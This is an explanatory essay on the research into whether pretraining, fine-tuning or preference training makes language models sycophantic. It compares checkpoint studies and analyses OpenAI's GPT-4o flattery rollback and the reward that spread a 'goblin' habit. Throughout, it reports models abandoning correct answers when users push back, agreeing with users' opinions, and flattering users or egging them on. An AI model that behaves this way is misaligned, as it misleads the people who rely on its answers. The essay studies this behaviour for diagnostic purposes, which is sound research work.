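In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported evidence against the common view that training with human preferences causes sycophancy. They gave models a short biography of a user with a stated opinion, then asked which of two positions the model supported. Large pretrained models already tended to pick the user's position, and reinforcement learning from human feedback neither strengthened nor removed the tendency. But a 2023 rerun of one of these tests on OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy. Wei and colleagues found that instruction-tuned PaLM models were more sycophantic than the base models, and that sycophancy increased with model size.

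*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure sycophancy. Most studies report how often a model changes its answer. That rate depends on how much the user's claim influences the model and how firmly the model held its initial answer.

To separate the two, they tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. All had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Tülu 3 shares its base model with Llama 3.1. The questions came from four multiple-choice sets covering academic subjects, school science, common misconceptions and general facts. Each question appeared first alone, then after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B."

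Let p₀ be the model's probabilities without the sentence and p its probabilities with it. For the model's own answer a and the answer x that the sentence names,

lead = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x)

push = lead − (log p(a) − log p(x))

The lead measures firmness, and the push measures how much the sentence reduces the lead. The model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

For example, suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the wrong answer named in the claim 20%. The right answer leads by log 3 in log-odds, or about 1.1, so a claim that shifts the log-odds by 2 toward the wrong answer changes the model's answer. If a chat model gives the same two answers 98% and 0.5%, the lead is about 5.3. A shift of 3 leaves its answer unchanged, even though the claim influenced the chat model more.

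### Two behaviors with different origins

Post-training, meaning all the stages after pretraining, multiplied the typical lead of a model's top answer over the runner-up by about two to twenty, while accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. The user's claim shifted the models at least as much after post-training as before, but the post-trained models changed their answers less often because their leads were larger.

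Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred to some more than others. A professor's statement had more effect than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues checked whether ten such comparisons went in the same direction in a base model and its released descendant. Across all lineages and question sets, 196 of 200 did.

The order came from pretraining, but in the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral lineages, much of the strength of the deference came from post-training. Just mentioning an option, without endorsing it, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, a statement from the professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a mention. In the released models from these three lineages, it added two to four.

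Yao and colleagues also objected after the model answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They left the OLMo 2 base model out of this test because it stopped answering with a letter. The other base models largely kept their correct answers. Every post-trained checkpoint they could compare with its base gave up correct answers more often than its base did. Even on the fifth of questions where their answers were firmest, released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

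| Test | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of a claim placed before the question | Present, and dependent on the source | Mostly the same order, often stronger |
| Answers changed by that claim | More | Fewer |
| Answers changed by a plain objection | Few | More |
| Answers changed by an objection that names another answer | Varies by model | 61–100% |

Post-training would appear to reduce sycophancy if a researcher counted answers changed after a claim in the prompt, but to create it if the researcher counted answers changed after an objection. Both counts are called an answer-change rate, although they measure different behaviors.

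This distinction doesn't explain why the 2023 rerun produced a different result from Perez and colleagues' study, because the rerun also put the user's opinion in the prompt and so measured the same behavior. The companies' base models may have learned different things from different data.

It also does not fully explain the finding in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) that base models are generally swayed much less by hints and similar cues than aligned models are. In the study by Yao and colleagues, by contrast, base models changed their answers more often after a claim in the prompt. The two studies used different cues, and *How Does Alignment Tuning* included a fake earlier answer from the assistant, which is closer to a conversation.

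### Evidence that base models give way too

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and found that most models gave way to users who disagreed with them before any post-training. They showed each model a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, using "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the researchers measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

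In OLMo 3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when a late phase of pretraining introduced data containing instructions. In Apertus 8B, it stayed fairly low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 lineages, it typically changed by 11 points, in either direction, between the base and released models.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Yao and colleagues counted only correct answers the model had chosen itself, whereas Huang and Cai's models often had to defend a verdict they wouldn't have given. A model that abandons "acceptable" in the peanut story may just be correcting an answer someone else wrote. Huang and Cai's questions also had only two possible answers, so any objection to one implies the other is right. Yao and colleagues' base models also kept their answers less reliably on a set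 of two-option questions.

Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. They also report high rates of sycophancy in base models. They tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. The table averages their results across the three models.

| Test | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
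|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under rebuttal | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates or protects the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The rebuttals escalated from simple disagreement to justifications and citations, so the test measured more than how models react to a plain objection. A base model that defers to authority in its prompt might well defer to a citation too. The researchers also had to filter out more malformed answers from the base models.

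On average, most of the increase in the other two tests came before preference training, but some individual results are odd. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came during its final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, even though rewarding checkably correct answers doesn't obviously favor agreeing with someone's politics.

### What changes between two stages

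Supervised fine-tuning and preference training differ in data and duration as well as in loss, and the first fine-tuning stage usually also introduces a chat format. If sycophancy rises between two checkpoints, any of these changes could be responsible. Huang and Cai acknowledge that they can identify where a change occurs but can't isolate its cause, and Yao and colleagues say they can't tell which part of a training recipe produces which behavior.

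Yao and colleagues tested one of these ingredients, the chat format, by running the base models in it and the chat models in the plain format. They found that the format neither created nor removed the behavior. This only checks the format used during testing, so training on conversations could still have taught a model something it also does outside them.

A percentage-point change can understate the effect of a late training stage if an earlier stage left little room for an increase. SmolLM3 already agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training left that rate unchanged. But even if preference training had doubled the odds of agreement, the rate would have risen by only about 4 points, to 95.7%. The same doubling would raise a rate of 50% to 67%.

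Preference training may also act through an earlier stage. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the fine-tuning data was written by other models that had already gone through preference training. If those models had learned sycophancy from human preferences, a new model could pick it up from their data during supervised fine-tuning. The new model's checkpoints would then show when it acquired the behavior but not where the behavior came from.

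Yang and colleagues tried to trace the source of sycophancy by finding a direction in each model's activations associated with it, then measuring how strongly the training data activated that direction. Fine-tuning data and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. This suggests the models were exposed to more sycophancy during fine-tuning, though the researchers caution that the scores don't establish causation.

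The OLMo 3 preference data are a good reason for that caution. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), probes for sycophancy responded to much the same parts of these data as random probes did. Yet a comparison of training stages showed that OLMo 3 began giving in much more often at the preference stage, so Blank and colleagues narrowed down the cause by training new models on different parts of that stage's data. The part that paired answers from a large and a small model produced more sycophancy than the full dataset, while the part labeled by an AI judge produced less than half the effect.

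### Models that share a base

Models with the same base inherited the same habits from pretraining, so comparing them removes one source of confusion. Huang and Cai found that such models can still differ greatly in which questions they change their answers to when met with disagreement. Hermes 3 had a 12% chance of changing its verdict on the peanut story without disagreement and a 94% chance with it. For Meta's chat model, built on the same Llama base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

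The same study also listed the fifth of questions on which each model was most sensitive to pressure. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the list from its own preference-training checkpoint matched 90% of the released model's list. The closest list from another model with the same base matched 50%, and a random list would match about 20%. Training can therefore change which users get bad answers while the average rate of sycophancy stays almost constant.

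Five versions of OLMo 3 come closer to a retraining test because they all went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, but on different tasks. Huang and Cai used the base model's reactions to pressure to predict each version's reactions, after accounting for how the base model behaved without pressure. This removed 94% of the remaining error for the version trained on mathematics, but only 33% for the one trained on following instructions. The choice of task seems to matter, although each version comes from a single training run.

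The same problem affects comparisons between language models and brains. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activations of several versions of Llama 3.1 8B with brain scans of 170 people who were thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. The ordinary chat version's activations resembled brain activity during both more and less creative responses, while those of a version optimized for creativity resembled it only during more creative ones.

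Ismayilzada and colleagues describe these results as correlational. They write that a causal claim would require training one fixed base model under each objective, with matched data and matched amounts of generated text. They included two partial controls that used the same starting model and creativity data as the optimized version, but with ordinary fine-tuning or preference training. Both kept the resemblance to the less creative responses, which suggests that the optimization method mattered and not just the data. But the estimates are noisy, and the confidence intervals overlap considerably in at least one version of the analysis.

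### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Comparisons between releases are even harder when a company doesn't publish its data or intermediate checkpoints. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

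The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

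Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, and the rollback took about a day.

It's plausible that the ratings were partly responsible. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and experiments with preference models show that this preference can affect what a model says. The small group of users who tried the update before its release also seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that point, and it released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

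But the rollback is weak evidence about the effect of the ratings, because it replaced the whole update with an older model and so reversed every change at once. The three changes that OpenAI names alone allow eight combinations, and the public saw only the two with all three changes or none. The new system prompt had also altered the model's behavior before the rollback began, so an improvement that week wouldn't be due entirely to the older model.

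The changes may also have mattered only in combination. Suppose the original reward scores agreeing answers 0.6 points lower than corrections. One change adds 0.4 to the score for agreement and another adds 0.3. Either change alone leaves corrections ahead, but together they put agreement ahead by 0.1. Testing each change separately would then miss the problem, and neither change would be the sole cause.

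Retraining the model without the ratings, while keeping everything else the same, could show what effect the ratings had. OpenAI's two accounts don't report such an experiment or give a measured rate of sycophancy before or after the update.

### How OpenAI traced its goblins

A later case has better evidence about the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. After GPT-5.4, the company noticed that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

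That concentration doesn't prove that training caused the habit. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, and a playful model might mention goblins without being rewarded for it. So OpenAI compared how the reward for the Nerdy personality scored different answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher on average than answers without. This comes close to measuring the within-prompt covariance that predicts the effect of training.

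The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it. Something else in training that favored mentions of creatures regardless of the prompt could produce the same pattern, although the Nerdy reward stood out from the other rewards in the company's audit.

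The habit could also outlast the reward because OpenAI reused some of its models' answers as fine-tuning data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The reward probably encouraged the habit, but the evidence doesn't show whether the reward favored mentions of the creatures themselves. Answers with goblins may have scored well because they were more playful in other ways, just as answers that agree with the user can score well because they are warm. A simple check would be to replace "goblin" with a less colorful word in the same answers and score them again.

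OpenAI's remedy doesn't isolate the cause either, because the company both removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. If goblins disappear from later models, either change could explain it. The drop in GPT-5.4's goblin mentions in March is even less informative about training, because it came from retiring the Nerdy personality. Users had stopped sending the prompt that brought out the habit, but the model's weights hadn't necessarily changed.
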